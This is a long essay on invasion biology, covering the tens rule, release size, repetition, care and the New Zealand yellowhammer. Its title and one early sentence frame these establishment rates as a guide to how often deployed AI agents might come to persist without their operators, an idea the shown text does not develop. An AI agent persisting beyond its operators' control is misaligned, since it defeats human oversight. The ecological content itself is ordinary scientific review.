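# Establishment rates of deliberate introductions and accidental arrivals, and what they imply for AI agents

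## How establishment is counted and what the tens rule says

Invasion biology is the branch of ecology that studies species people have moved outside their native range. People introduced some of these species deliberately. Acclimatisation societies in North America imported songbirds from the Old World, gardeners ordered ornamental shrubs, and furriers brought American mink to Europe. Other species arrived by accident, such as the rats on early ships from Europe to North America, or the insects and mussels in modern cargo. Many arrivals die out. Biologists say a species has established when it forms a population that sustains itself without further releases or human care.

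The establishment rate is the share of introductions that lead to an established population. The traditional figure is about one in ten, which ecologists call the tens rule. It has shaped official assessments of which imports are risky. It could also serve as a first guess at how often deliberately deployed AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal) might come to persist without their operators. How good this guess is depends on what ecologists counted and on whether the species they counted were introduced deliberately or accidentally.

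### Stages and pathways

An invasion has four stages. In transport, people carry a species beyond its native range, knowingly or not. In introduction, the species arrives in the new region outside captivity or cultivation. In establishment, it forms a self-sustaining population, and in spread, that population extends its range well beyond the starting point. A species can stop at any stage. A report of the US National Academies (2002) lists what stops small populations of insects and other newcomers: a hostile climate, too little food, no hosts or mates, competitors, predators, and random events that a large population would survive. A plant species is called casual if it grows outside cultivation, sometimes for decades, but only because new seed or new plants keep arriving. It counts as introduced but not as established.

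In 2008, Hulme and colleagues sorted the pathways by which species reach a new region into six categories. The Convention on Biological Diversity, the United Nations treaty on conservation, later proposed a refined version with 44 subcategories as a global standard. *Primary and secondary invasion pathways*, by Canavan, Avery and colleagues, traces this history and gives many of the examples below.

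| Pathway | How the species gets there | Imported on purpose? | Set free on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | People turn it loose, stock it or plant it in the wild | Yes | Yes |
| Escape | It gets out of a garden, farm, aquarium or cage | Yes | No |
| Contaminant | It travels in or on goods, like fire ants in soil | No | No |
| Stowaway | It travels on a vehicle or container, like zebra mussels in ballast water | No | No |
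| Corridor | It moves by itself along a canal or other built link | No | No |
| Unaided | It spreads by itself from a region where people had introduced it | No | No |

Release and escape are both deliberate pathways, but only in a release do people intend the species to live in the wild. A game agency that frees a thousand pheasants wants wild pheasants, and it can choose the place, season and number. A nursery that imports a shrub wants it to grow in gardens, so if birds carry its seeds into a forest, the introduction is accidental even though the import was intentional. Studies of whether human intention helps a species establish should therefore separate releases from escapes.

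Published data often do not separate releases from escapes. Canavan and colleagues label lantana and Japanese knotweed as releases, although both were moved as ornamental plants and would count as escapes wherever they spread from gardens on their own. They give invasive carp in the United States both labels, because people imported the fish in the 1970s for aquaculture and to control water weeds, and the fish then got into rivers. A "deliberate" label in a database may therefore mean only that someone imported the species on purpose.

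One shipment can also contain both deliberate and accidental arrivals. Traders sent "marimo moss balls", a green alga sold for aquariums, from Ukraine to pet shops across the United States, and zebra mussels came inside them as contaminants. It is also hard to say what counts as a single introduction, because one import can reach shops across a continent before any population has established, and every tank emptied into a pond is then a separate chance for one to establish.

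### The tens rule

The British ecologist Mark Williamson proposed the tens rule with Brown in 1986 and restated it in 1996, in his own book and in a paper with Fitter. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) divides the rule into three steps. About 10% of the species that people transport beyond their native range escape or are released into the wild, about 10% of those establish, and about 10% of the established species become invasive or turn into pests. A thousand transported species would yield a hundred introduced species, ten established ones and one invasive species or pest.

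Williamson used 10% to stand for a range of 5% to 20%, which he derived from confidence intervals and some other considerations. The range widens when the rates for successive steps are multiplied. If both steps from introduction to pest have a rate of 10%, then 1% of introduced species become pests, but the rule allows anything from 0.25% to 4%.

The evidence for the tens rule came largely from land plants in Britain, but others then applied it far more widely. According to the Cary Institute's *Undesirable Expatriates*, the 1% figure for introduced species dominated risk assessment for invasive species in the mid-2000s, for animals as well as plants. Exceptions were known early. The National Academies report gives an estimated establishment rate of 10% for insect species introduced to a new range, and cites Williamson and Fitter's 1996 paper for a rate of about 33% among insects that specialists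 had selected and released to control pests. The rate for deliberate releases is about three times as high, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of careful release from the effect of choosing suitable insects.

The establishment rate counts only introduced species, meaning those that have reached the wild. A species that lives only in greenhouses, flower beds or cages has passed only the transport stage, so it is left out of the denominator and does not count as a failure to establish. Galera and Sudnik-Wójcikowska (2011) looked for plants that had escaped from botanic gardens in Poland and put the proportion at 3%, lower than the tens rule would suggest. Their figure measures the step from cultivation into the wild. Suppose a garden grows 1,000 foreign species, 30 escape, and 3 of those establish. The establishment rate is then 10%, in line with the rule, while only 0.3% of the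 garden's species have established. Both figures are correct, so a writer can make deliberate imports look harmless by quoting the lower one or dangerous by quoting the higher one.

Deliberate release removes the filter between import and the wild. When an agency stocks a lake, for example, every species it stocks is introduced by definition. Whether intention also makes a species more likely to sustain itself once introduced is an open question. The tens rule doesn't address it, because the rule doesn't account for the pathway, the number of individuals, or any care they received.

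### Species, releases and individuals

The same records can produce very different rates even when the denominator is fixed. Suppose people have released four bird species on a hypothetical island.

| Species | Releases | Birds released | Releases that founded a lasting population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1,200 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 150 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 1,400 | 4 |

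Two of the four species established, so the rate per species is 50%. Four of the twenty releases succeeded, so the rate per release is 20%. The 1,400 birds founded four populations, so the rate per individual is about 0.3%, or one population for every 350 birds. All three rates are correct, but they measure different things, so a per-species rate from one study can't be meaningfully compared with a per-release rate from another.

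If each release of a species succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n releases succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 10%, a species has a 10% chance of establishing after one release, 52% after seven and 88% after twenty. A species-level rate of 50% is therefore compatible with a release-level rate of 10% if people released each species about seven times. Real releases are not independent, since a species in the wrong climate will fail every time. Repetition still raises the chance of establishment, but by less than the formula suggests.

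The European starling is a success when establishment is counted by species, since it is now abundant throughout the United States, but at least one of its releases failed. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* describes a release of 35 pairs around Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892. An observer reported some starlings there in 1901, and according to one early account they were increasing well. But a later author gave 1943 as the first record of the species in Oregon, so the Portland birds had evidently died out. Because establishment is a claim about the long run, the result depends on when someone checks, and a contemporary could easily have recorded the Portland release as a success.

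The choice of unit affects the comparison between deliberate and accidental arrivals. When people released a species on purpose, a society or an agency may have recorded how many animals it freed and where. Nobody counts the beetles that arrive by accident in a container of timber. Species is therefore often the only unit available for both kinds of arrival, but a count of species doesn't show how many times each one arrived. If deliberate introductions involve more attempts per species, they will have a higher establishment rate per species even when a single attempt is no more likely to succeed than an accidental arrival.

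### Tests of the establishment step

Researchers have tested the rule many times since the 1990s, and most of the rates they found for animals are well above those it predicts. In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2005) studied birds, mammals and freshwater fish that people had moved from either continent to the other between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries. About 50% of the introduced species established, and about 50% of those spread. An introduced vertebrate therefore had around a one in four chance of becoming invasive, compared with the one in a hundred that risk assessors were using.

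The same study found that only about 5% of the vertebrate species native to one continent were ever introduced to the other. People moved animals they hunted, kept or sold, along with a few that live close to humans, so the selection was presumably unrepresentative. The 50% rate applies to that selection, not to vertebrates in general.

Results for fish and other aquatic species are similar. García-Berthou, Alcaraz and colleagues (2005), in *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe*, examined 123 species introduced into six European countries and found that 63% established on average. They also found that the species now established in many countries were there because people had introduced them to more countries, not because they were better at establishing. This is the same repetition effect as in the invented island example.

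*Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke 2008) extended the comparison worldwide and found that both groups established far more often than the tens rule predicts. The blog post *Mammals better invaders than birds*, which summarizes the paper, reports that 79% of introduced mammals established.

*Predicting establishment success for alien reptiles and amphibians* (Bomford, Kraus and colleagues, 2008) has the largest of these data sets, with 1,995 records for 596 species. Of these records, 1,028 were successes and 967 were failures, a success rate of 51.5%. Each record covers one species in one jurisdiction, meaning a country or, in North America, a state or province. If people had released a gecko thirty times in Florida and one release took hold, the data set would show one success. The literature did not allow the researchers to follow each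 release separately, so the rate per release must be lower than 51.5%, possibly much lower. However, they counted even populations that lasted several decades before dying out as failures, which lowers the reported rate.

Success rates in these data varied widely around the average. Frogs and toads succeeded in 62% of cases, lizards and snakes in 55%, turtles in 36% and crocodilians in 11%. All 34 species that had reached more than ten jurisdictions had established in at least one of them. This would be likely from the average rate alone, because at 51.5% per jurisdiction, eleven independent attempts would all fail only about once in three thousand times.

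Establishment rates also varied by place. In Britain 24% of the introduced species established, and in California 21%. The paper's figures for Florida are inconsistent. Its table lists 47 successes and 33 failures, a success rate of 59%, but its text gives the rate as 41%, which is the share that failed.

Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012) did a similar study explicitly to test the tens rule. They had 206 successful and 165 failed records for amphibians, and 560 successful and 641 failed records for reptiles. Their mean establishment rates were 67% for amphibians and 62% for reptiles, with no reliable difference between the two groups. Dividing successes by all records instead gives 56% and 47%. The means are presumably higher because they average over places or species, so a location with two records counts as much as one with fifty. Either way, the rates are several times the rule's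 10%. Rates were lower in Europe and North America, where Ferreira and colleagues expected the best data, but still above 10%. This fits the suspicion that many failures go unrecorded in poorly documented regions, which makes establishment rates there look higher than they are.

Reviews of the whole literature agree with the individual tests. In their 2012 survey of six leading hypotheses, Jeschke and colleagues found 74 tests of the tens rule, 50 of them on the step from introduction to establishment. They scored a test as supporting the rule if the rate was between 5% and 20%, as undecided if it was below 5% or between 20% and 25%, and as questioning the rule if it was above 25%. The rule was among the poorly supported hypotheses. Their scoring was lopsided because low rates could never count against the rule, but this doesn't explain the many high rates.

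Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, pooled 102 tests from 65 publications and found no support for the tens rule. They proposed replacing it with 50% for vertebrates and 25% for other organisms, particularly plants and invertebrates. These figures are averages across the successive steps of an invasion, so they are not pure establishment rates. The "twenties rule" of Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) concerns a later step. It holds that about 20% of established non-native plants become invasive, and has no bearing on how many establish in the first place. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* (2026) still lists the tens rule as one of several standing hypotheses and reports the 25% figure as its proposed successor, without a new test of either.

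So 10% is too low for the vertebrates in these records, and probably for most other groups, even allowing for some unrecorded failures. Almost all these tests mix deliberate and accidental introductions, so they don't show that deliberate ones establish more often. Jeschke and Strayer chose larger vertebrates partly because people had often moved them on purpose and kept better records, but the Cary Institute's account of their work includes mink that escaped from captivity and rats that stowed away. Most of the reptiles and amphibians in Bomford and colleagues' data travelled through the pet trade, and accidental cargo shipments were the next most common route. Theory offers little help, because none of the 39 major hypotheses classified in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* (Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues, 2024) was originally designed to answer questions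 about which pathways species use.

The pathway of introduction does not explain the split between 50% for vertebrates and 25% for invertebrates and plants. People moved many vertebrates deliberately, and most invertebrates came by accident, but gardeners and farmers also imported a great many plants on purpose.

A pooled establishment rate is a weighted average, so the separate rates for deliberate and accidental arrivals cannot be worked out from it alone. Suppose four in five of the species in a data set were deliberate introductions and half of all the species established. Deliberate and accidental arrivals may both have established at 50%, or the deliberate ones at 60% and the accidental ones at 10%.

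## Models and experiments on release size, repetition and care

People who introduce a species on purpose can decide how many individuals to release, how often to release them and how well to look after them. The size of an accidental arrival depends on what happened to be in the cargo. Ecologists use the term propagule pressure for the number of individuals introduced to an area, including seeds and eggs, which depends on how many releases there are and how many individuals are in each. If propagule pressure largely determines which introductions succeed, deliberate introductions could establish more often just because they are bigger and more frequent.

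### The basic model

Suppose that each released individual has a chance p of founding a lasting population, meaning that its line of descendants never dies out. The formula given earlier for repeated releases also works for individuals. If people release N of them and the fate of each line is independent of the others, every line dies out with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one survives is

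P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.02, a release of 5 individuals has about a 10% chance of establishing, a release of 50 has a 64% chance, and a release of 500 is almost certain to succeed.

In the simplest model, individuals give birth at a constant rate b and die at a constant rate d, and p equals 1 − d/b when b is greater than d. A p of 0.02 then corresponds to 98 deaths for every 100 births. If deaths equal or outnumber births, p is zero and a release of any size eventually dies out.

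Independence is a strong assumption, because real animals and plants share a site and its weather, and most need each other to reproduce. It implies that only the total number of individuals matters, so ten releases of 50 would do exactly as well as one release of 500.

Differences between sites are the easiest of these complications to add. Suppose only 40% of possible release sites are habitable for a species, and p is zero at the rest. The formula becomes P = 0.4 × [1 − (1 − p)^N]. A release of 5 now has about a 4% chance, a release of 50 has 25%, and a release of 500 has 40%. Larger releases can't raise the chance above 40%, because the other 60% of sites are uninhabitable. Using more sites can, and if people release 50 individuals at each of ten sites picked at random, the chance that at least one population establishes is about 95%.

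### Why small populations die out

A small population can die out by chance even in suitable habitat. The National Academies report gives the example of a species that breeds once a year and whose members each have a 20% chance of surviving long enough to breed. In a population of 10, the probability that all of them die before breeding is 0.8^10, or about 11%. In a population of 50, it is below 0.002%. A population that stayed at 10 would face this risk every year and have a 43% chance of dying out within five years. The report cites about 50 individuals as a common estimate of the size below which chance can wipe out a population of a species with separate sexes, although the figure varies with the circumstances.

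Bad years, unlike chance deaths, affect every member of a population together. Seed-eating insects might destroy 80% of a plant's seed whether there are fifty plants or five thousand. A large population is more likely to have survivors, but a run of bad years can reduce it to the size at which chance deaths become dangerous. Fires, floods and droughts are more extreme versions of the same problem. In some models of such catastrophes, a population's average survival time grows only with the logarithm of its size, so increasing it from 1,000 individuals to 10,000 adds no more time than increasing it from 100 to 1,000.

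Small populations can also suffer from an Allee effect, a decline in survival or reproduction when too few others of the same species are nearby. Animals may fail to find mates, defend themselves less well against predators, or breed with close relatives. Biologists distinguish a component Allee effect, in which one part of fitness, such as mating success, falls at low numbers, from a demographic Allee effect, in which the growth rate of the whole population falls. The first doesn't always lead to the second, because animals that struggle to find a mate may also have more food.

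When a demographic Allee effect is strong, there is a threshold below which the population shrinks. One common way to write this is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

where N is the current population, r sets the pace of change, K is the number the habitat can support and A is the threshold. If A is 80 and K is much larger, a population of 50 declines and a population of 100 grows. Some parasitic wasps show how this could happen. An unmated female produces only sons, so if the wasps spread out too thinly to find each other, the next generation has too few females and the population collapses. According to the National Academies report, modelling of these insects found that the Allee effect limited establishment more than environmental variation or a lack of genetic diversity did.

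### One large release or many small ones

Now suppose that only 30% of years are favourable and that every individual released in any other year dies. A single release of 500 succeeds about 30% of the time, because a release that large almost always succeeds in a favourable year. A release of 50 has a 30% chance of a favourable year and a 64% chance of success within it, or 19% overall. If the same 500 animals are instead released in ten yearly groups of 50, the chance that every group fails is 0.81^10, so at least one succeeds about 88% of the time.

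An Allee threshold can reverse this result. If any group smaller than 80 dies out, and each group disappears before the next arrives, all ten releases of 50 fail. The table compares the two strategies for p = 0.02.

| Conditions | One release of 500 | Ten releases of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every site and year is suitable | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 40% of sites are habitable, all releases at one site | 40% | 40% |
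| 40% of sites are habitable, each release at a different site | 40% | 95% |
| 30% of years are favourable, one release a year | 30% | 88% |
| 30% of years are favourable, and groups under 80 die out | 30% | 0% |

In the last case, a compromise of five yearly releases of 100 does better. Each release would exceed the threshold, and if they otherwise follow the basic model, at least one succeeds about 78% of the time. Releasers should therefore divide their stock into as many groups as they can without making any group too small to grow.

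More detailed simulations by the ecologist F. S. Grevstad, summarized in the National Academies report, gave similar results for insects released to control weeds. With an Allee effect and fairly constant conditions, one large introduction was the most likely to succeed. When conditions varied greatly, many small introductions did better. An Allee effect and highly variable conditions together were worse than the sum of their separate effects, because a few bad years could push a population below the size from which it could recover.

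These calculations assume that a population is safe once it survives its first year and that each repeated release is a separate attempt. In practice, a later release often joins the survivors of an earlier one, which can help by adding mates and genetic variety or hurt by adding competition.

### What care changes

Care can alter every part of the model. Someone who knows where a species can live will avoid uninhabitable sites, which in the example above raises the chance for a release of 50 from 25% to 64%. Watering and feeding make some bad years tolerable. Predator control lowers the death rate, which raises p.

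The effect on p can be large. If a fence keeps out predators and reduces deaths from 98 to 80 for every 100 births, p rises from 0.02 to 0.20. Five animals then have a 67% chance of founding a lasting population instead of 10%. That is slightly better than the chance fifty animals would have without the fence.

If the keepers remove the fence when the population reaches 100, and deaths go back to 98 per 100 births, the population still has an 87% chance of lasting. Overall, the five original animals have a 58% chance of founding a population that lasts, nearly six times their chance with no protection. A short period of care can have a lasting effect because most of the risk comes while the population is small.

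The botanist Richard Mack has argued that growers shelter the first few cultivated plants from the droughts, frosts and grazing that would often kill a small wild population, and that by the time the care ends there may be enough plants to survive without it. Ricciardi, Jones and colleagues cite Mack's work in *Expanding the Propagule Pressure Concept to Understand the Impact of Biological Invasions* (2011) and treat cultivation as an additional dimension of propagule pressure, along with the physical condition of the individuals on release.

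But care can also keep a population going where it could never sustain itself. If deaths would outnumber births without that care, p is zero, and the population will die out after the keepers leave, whether it has 100 members or 10,000. Until then it may breed, grow and look like a success. A constant supply of new individuals can have the same effect. Ricciardi and colleagues note that in rare cases it keeps an unsustainable population large enough to do ecological damage. For example, repeated releases of domestic cats have harmed native wildcats through interbreeding.

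Care therefore raises the true establishment rate and can also inflate the recorded one. Telling these effects apart requires checking the population well after the last feeding, watering or release. The wait needs to be longer when care has produced a larger population, because a large population takes longer to disappear.

### Laboratory tests of number and size

Experiments can hold the species and the total number of individuals constant, which historical records rarely allow. In *Parsing propagule pressure*, Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018) did this with red flour beetles. They founded 842 populations in small plastic boxes, adding 20 beetles to each either all at once or in equal batches, one per generation (two of ten, four of five or five of four). The food was almost entirely corn flour, which was new to the beetles and so poor that the researchers expected populations to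 grow by only about 20% per generation. On the beetles' usual food, a population could more than triple in that time. Half of the boxes had the same food throughout, and in the others its quality varied randomly from one generation to the next.

After seven generations, about 98% of the populations founded in five batches were still alive, compared with about 80% of those founded in one batch or two. The paper's title credits the number of introductions, not their size. However, the single-batch populations had by then gone much longer without new beetles, so they had had more time to die out. When Koontz and colleagues instead checked each population three generations after its last batch, survival was 99% for five batches, which was not reliably different from survival for one. Two batches did worst, at 92%. Populations founded in more batches were still generally larger at this point,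 so repetition had some benefit, but much of the apparent advantage in survival came from the timing of the check.

Koontz and colleagues estimated from their model that a box could support about 14 beetles, fewer than the 20 they introduced, because the beetles eat their own eggs when crowded. In the boxes that received more than one batch, the surviving populations grew larger than expected, averaging more than 45 beetles by the seventh generation. By then, 101 of the 842 populations had died out.

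The experiment also shows how new arrivals can hide failure. Of the 602 populations that received more than one batch, 104 died out and were restarted by a later batch, 12 of them more than once. A surveyor who visited only after each new batch would have recorded continuous survival. At the end, 82% of the restarted populations were alive, compared with 92% of the others.

Fluctuating food had no detectable effect on whether populations survived to the seventh generation, although it did make them smaller. This is limited evidence against the bad-years argument because the fluctuations were mild. Expected growth ranged from a 12% decline to a 33% increase per generation, whereas in the calculation above, a bad year kills everything. The researchers also introduced females that had already mated, which removed one common source of an Allee effect.

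Populations in the boxes survived at least as well as Koontz and colleagues' computer simulations predicted. The simulations left out evolution, and the researchers suspect that the beetles adapted to the corn flour or that new arrivals reduced inbreeding, but they did not test either explanation directly. Some eggs were also accidentally transferred between boxes. To correct for this, the researchers counted a population as extinct once it had fallen to a single beetle with no more batches to come.

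Other experiments gave conflicting results on repetition. In one described by Koontz and colleagues, several small introductions of Pacific oysters led to 65% greater abundance than a single large one. In another, with a small freshwater crustacean, a single large introduction produced bigger populations and better survival. Conditions may explain part of the difference. In *Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment*, Saccaggi, Wilson and Terblanche (2021) found that the number of introductions mattered more for flies at extreme temperatures. Adding the flies gradually helped in the cold but hurt in the heat.

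Vercken, Vincent and colleagues (2013), in *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, studied how the number of founders interacts with habitat size. They used a tiny parasitic wasp that lays its eggs inside moth eggs, and started 108 populations, each with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 mated females. Each population received either two or ten patches of moth eggs per generation. The wasps came from three strains collected in Taiwan, Vietnam and Réunion.

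The number of founders had no effect on extinction over five generations when there were ten patches, but with two patches, populations founded by five or fewer females were much more likely to die out. Most extinctions happened in the third generation or later, after the populations had grown to their habitat's limit. By then a population founded by one female could be as large as one founded by twenty, so low starting numbers can't have been the immediate cause of extinction. Vercken and colleagues suggest a genetic Allee effect, in which small founding groups lose too much genetic diversity. Their evidence for this is mixed, since a separate test of brother-sister mating found no harm from inbreeding in any strain. They also consider intense competition, which can turn small initial differences into very different outcomes.

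The strain of wasp also made a large difference. About 5% of the Réunion populations died out, compared with 40% to 60% of those from Taiwan and Vietnam, although all three strains belong to the same species and look identical. Testing strains before a deliberate release could make establishment much more likely, and in a historical comparison this improvement would be easy to mistake for an effect of release size or care.

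### Field releases of insects

Insects released to control weeds are useful for testing these ideas outdoors, because researchers can choose the release sizes and return to check the results. In *The effect of propagule size on the invasion of an alien insect*, Memmott, Craze and colleagues (2005) released a psyllid, a sap-sucking insect, in New Zealand to attack broom, an introduced shrub. They made 55 releases along a 135 km line: ten each of 2, 4, 10, 30 and 90 insects, and five of 270.

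Six years later, psyllids were present at 22 of the 55 sites, or 40%. Larger releases were more likely to establish, but release size mattered only in the first year, when most colonies were shrinking. A colony that survived the first year had a 96% chance of surviving afterwards if nobody destroyed the site. This fits the idea that protection is most valuable early on, and supports the assumption in the bad-years calculation that the first year decides most of the outcome.

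Some of the releases of two and four psyllids lasted at least five years, so there was no absolute minimum number. We can't tell from this study whether the number or size of releases matters more, because each site received only one release and larger releases also contained more insects in total.

*Experimental Invasions Using Biological Control Introductions* (Grevstad, 1999) reports releases of two leaf beetle species in New York State to control purple loosestrife, a wetland weed. The chance of establishment again increased with release size. But *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* describes a field population of one of these species that began with a single egg-carrying female and persisted for at least five years. A female that has already mated doesn't need to find a mate, although her offspring still have to find each other.

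In *Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects*, Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2021) released leaf beetles that had not yet mated, so the beetles had to find mates after release. They placed patches of potted plants at 30 isolated sites in New Zealand and released 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 beetles at each, with five sites for every release size. The chance of establishment increased with the number released. Population growth per beetle also rose with release size at first, then fell in the largest releases. A demographic Allee effect would produce the initial rise, and the later fall is consistent with competition for food. Williams and colleagues could not fully separate the Allee effect from bad luck, which also harms small groups most.

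Williams and colleagues count two earlier field experiments that found a demographic Allee effect in released insects, including Grevstad's, and two that did not, including the psyllid study. Sparse populations are hard to count accurately, so some Allee effects may have gone unnoticed.

"Establishment" also has a limited meaning in the leaf beetle experiment. The researchers watered the plants regularly, kept them on matting to stop them from rooting, and followed the beetles for a single season. The experiment showed that the beetles could reproduce in the field while people maintained their food supply, which is a lower standard than surviving without care. Because every patch received the same treatment, the experiment could not measure how much the watering helped. None of these field or laboratory experiments compared populations that received care with similar ones that did not, so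 the argument for care depends mainly on the models.

### The combined evidence on release size

In *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) carried out the first meta-analysis of propagule pressure. They screened about 3,000 papers and kept 56 studies, which reported 96 relationships between propagule pressure and establishment. The average effect was 0.47 on the scale they used (95% credible interval 0.34 to 0.59), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44. Propagule pressure is a fairly strong predictor of establishment, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

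To estimate how establishment depends on the number of founders, they combined raw data from 11 experiments that varied that number. Each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1, with a credible interval of 7.0 to 18.5. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance itself does not rise elevenfold. If 5 individuals have a 10% chance of establishing, the estimate implies about a 72% chance for 100 individuals of the same species in the same place. The difference in numbers alone could therefore produce a large gap in establishment rates between planned releases and handfuls of stowaways.

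Most of the increase in the chance of establishment happened between 10 and 100 individuals. Establishment was unlikely with 10 and very likely, though never certain, with 100. An agency that already releases several hundred animals at a time would therefore gain little from releasing several thousand. If its releases still fail, the site, the season or the species is a more likely cause than the number released.

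The average effect was about as strong in historical records as in experiments, and in local studies as in global ones. Cassey and colleagues also tested critics' suggestion that the whole pattern came from repeated analyses of the same bird releases in New Zealand. They grouped the studies that shared data and found that the New Zealand effect was strong, at 0.74, but not clearly different from the overall average. They found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

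Individual effects still varied a great deal, more within studies than between them. The clearest pattern was that effects were stronger in analyses of propagule pressure alone than in those that included other factors. One explanation is that propagule pressure is correlated with those factors, such as how many young a species produces each year, so its estimated effect includes part of theirs. The same problem would arise if people took better care of the species they released in large numbers. Cassey and colleagues did not include care among the factors they compared, so their average may include some of the effect of care.

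Plants showed weaker effects than animals, although only 10 of the 96 relationships involved plants. Cassey and colleagues suggest that many successful plants can reproduce without a partner and so suffer less from small numbers. *Biotic resistance and vegetative propagule pressure co-regulate the invasion success* reports an extreme case, in which a seaweed that grows from fragments established in every experimental tank within two months, at both low and high doses.

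The estimate of 11.1 is based on narrower evidence than the overall average, because it comes entirely from animals, mostly invertebrates, living in conditions the experimenters had chosen. Some experiments may have counted a population as established after only a few generations, and the delayed extinctions among Vercken and colleagues' wasps show that this can be too soon. Where many sites are uninhabitable, the odds of establishment can't keep rising at this rate, because even the largest releases will fail there.

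## Birds and mammals released by acclimatisation societies

Acclimatisation societies imported animals and plants and tried to establish them in a new country. They were active in New York in the 1850s, in Australia and New Zealand from about 1860, and later in Cincinnati and in Portland, Oregon. Their introductions were among the most deliberate ever made, because the societies chose the species, paid for the voyage, usually picked the release sites and often recorded how many animals they freed. In 1922 the naturalist George Thomson compiled the New Zealand records into a book, and most studies of release numbers in New Zealand birds depend on it.

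### What the societies wanted

The New Zealand societies wanted game to hunt and birdsong that reminded settlers of Britain, but they imported small birds mainly to control insects. Army worms and crickets were eating the crops, and native birds were declining along with their habitat. The societies' members included botanists, a geologist, a governor and a prime minister, but none of the scientists specialised in birds. The societies imported the yellowhammer to eat insects, although this bunting lives mainly on seeds, and took more than 15 years to accept their mistake.

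The societies were selective about which birds they released. *Factors Affecting the Release, Establishment and Spread of Introduced Birds* (Duncan, Blackburn and Cassey, 2006) lists 120 bird species released in New Zealand, more than a third of them ducks or game birds. Settlers released only 37 of the 214 species that breed in Britain, and most of those 37 were common, widespread birds that stay in Britain all year. Common birds were easier to catch, so the societies released them more often and in larger numbers. These birds also established more often, but that may be because species that are common at home cope well with farmland, so it is hard to separate the effect of releasing more birds from the effect of choosing suitable species.

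### The voyage

Many birds died at sea. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* (Moulton and Cropper, 2014) cites a shipment of 150 larks to Australia in 1860, of which seven arrived alive. *Lasting the distance* (Pipek, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) traces 122 ships that carried songbirds from Europe to New Zealand between 1850 and 1885. Usable survival figures existed for 37 of these voyages, which took 90 to 139 days. The median survival rate was 28%, and rates ranged from zero on the *Berar* in 1865 to 78% on the *Tintern Abbey* in 1875.

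The length of the voyage, the season, and a species' size and diet had no detectable effect on survival. Survival improved over the years, as large organised shipments replaced haphazard private ones. Richard Bills, a bird fancier from Brighton, or his son Henry accompanied many of the best shipments. Pipek and colleagues compared shipments from the same years and found that significantly more birds survived when one of the two men was on board. Blackbirds, thrushes and rooks sometimes travelled in individual cages. If their keepers had clipped their wings, the birds had to live in aviaries after the voyage until the feathers grew back.

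This is direct evidence that care helps birds survive the voyage, but not that it helps them afterwards. It also complicates the study of release numbers, because societies whose birds were well looked after had more to release. Some of the apparent effect of numbers may arise because birds from well-run ships were healthier.

Repeated attempts could also fail. Robins travelled on 29 of the ships and never established a population. Their survival rate on the voyage was low, but so was that of house sparrows, which became widespread.

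### The yellowhammer in New Zealand

The yellowhammer is the best case for following a species from ship to countryside. *How the Yellowhammer became a Kiwi* (Pipek, Pyšek and Blackburn, 2015) reconstructs its history from newspapers and the societies' minutes, letters and cashbooks, and identifies 25 ships that left for New Zealand with yellowhammers on board. The early shipments were tiny. The *Aloe*, for example, delivered four birds in 1863.

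| Region | Yellowhammers released | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson | 3 in 1863 or 1864 | No later sign of them |
| Otago | 8 in 1868, 31 in 1871 | Large numbers near the second release site by 1874 |
| Auckland | 14 or 16 in 1870, about 300 in 1871–72 | "Established and spreading" by August 1871, according to the society |
| Canterbury | 1 in 1867, 5 in 1868, 34 in 1873, 180 in 1875 | Flocks in the society's garden by March 1870 |
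| Hawke's Bay | 12 or 13 in 1873 | No separate early report |

Richard Bills insisted on freeing many birds in one place and letting them spread on their own, which makes sense if small groups struggle to find mates. Otago followed his advice, and so did Canterbury while he was in charge of its birds. In 1875, with Henry in charge, Canterbury sold most of its 180 birds to the public. Buyers had to take at least three pairs and release them within the region.

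It was also an offence to shoot introduced songbirds, and people killed native falcons and owls to stop them from eating the songbirds. Pipek and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, since settlers had also brought cats and rats. The climate was similar to Britain's, and farmers were turning forest into the fields and pasture that yellowhammers prefer.

By 1880 farmers had turned against yellowhammers. When the *Waimate* arrived that year with 22 more, the Canterbury society sent them on to Australia. People then put bounties on the birds, collected their eggs and spread poisoned grain. The population survived decades of this organised killing, so it did not depend on human care. Yellowhammers were living all over New Zealand by the 1900s, and they now reach about three times their density in similar habitats in Britain.

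It is less clear how many birds it took to establish the species. In Canterbury, the records show only nine yellowhammers arriving before people saw flocks in 1870. That September, the society listed the species among the birds it had successfully acclimatised. Another 214 birds arrived later. A researcher who uses the regional total would attribute the success to more than 200 birds, even though nine may have been enough.

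But the society may have declared success too early, as observers did with the starlings in Portland. Nobody can tell whether the flocks of 1870 would have lasted without the later shipments. The Auckland society's claim is weaker still, because it had released most of its birds that same year. However, the Auckland society wrote to its agent in London to stop sending yellowhammers, so imports to this region ended because the birds seemed established.

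The totals are also unreliable. Canterbury's surviving annual reports account for only 35 yellowhammers, because financial problems kept the society from publishing its 1875 report as a pamphlet and Thomson missed the largest shipment. Later authors counted 32 birds on Stewart Island as an introduction to New Zealand, although they had been caught in Otago.

### Establishment rates for New Zealand birds

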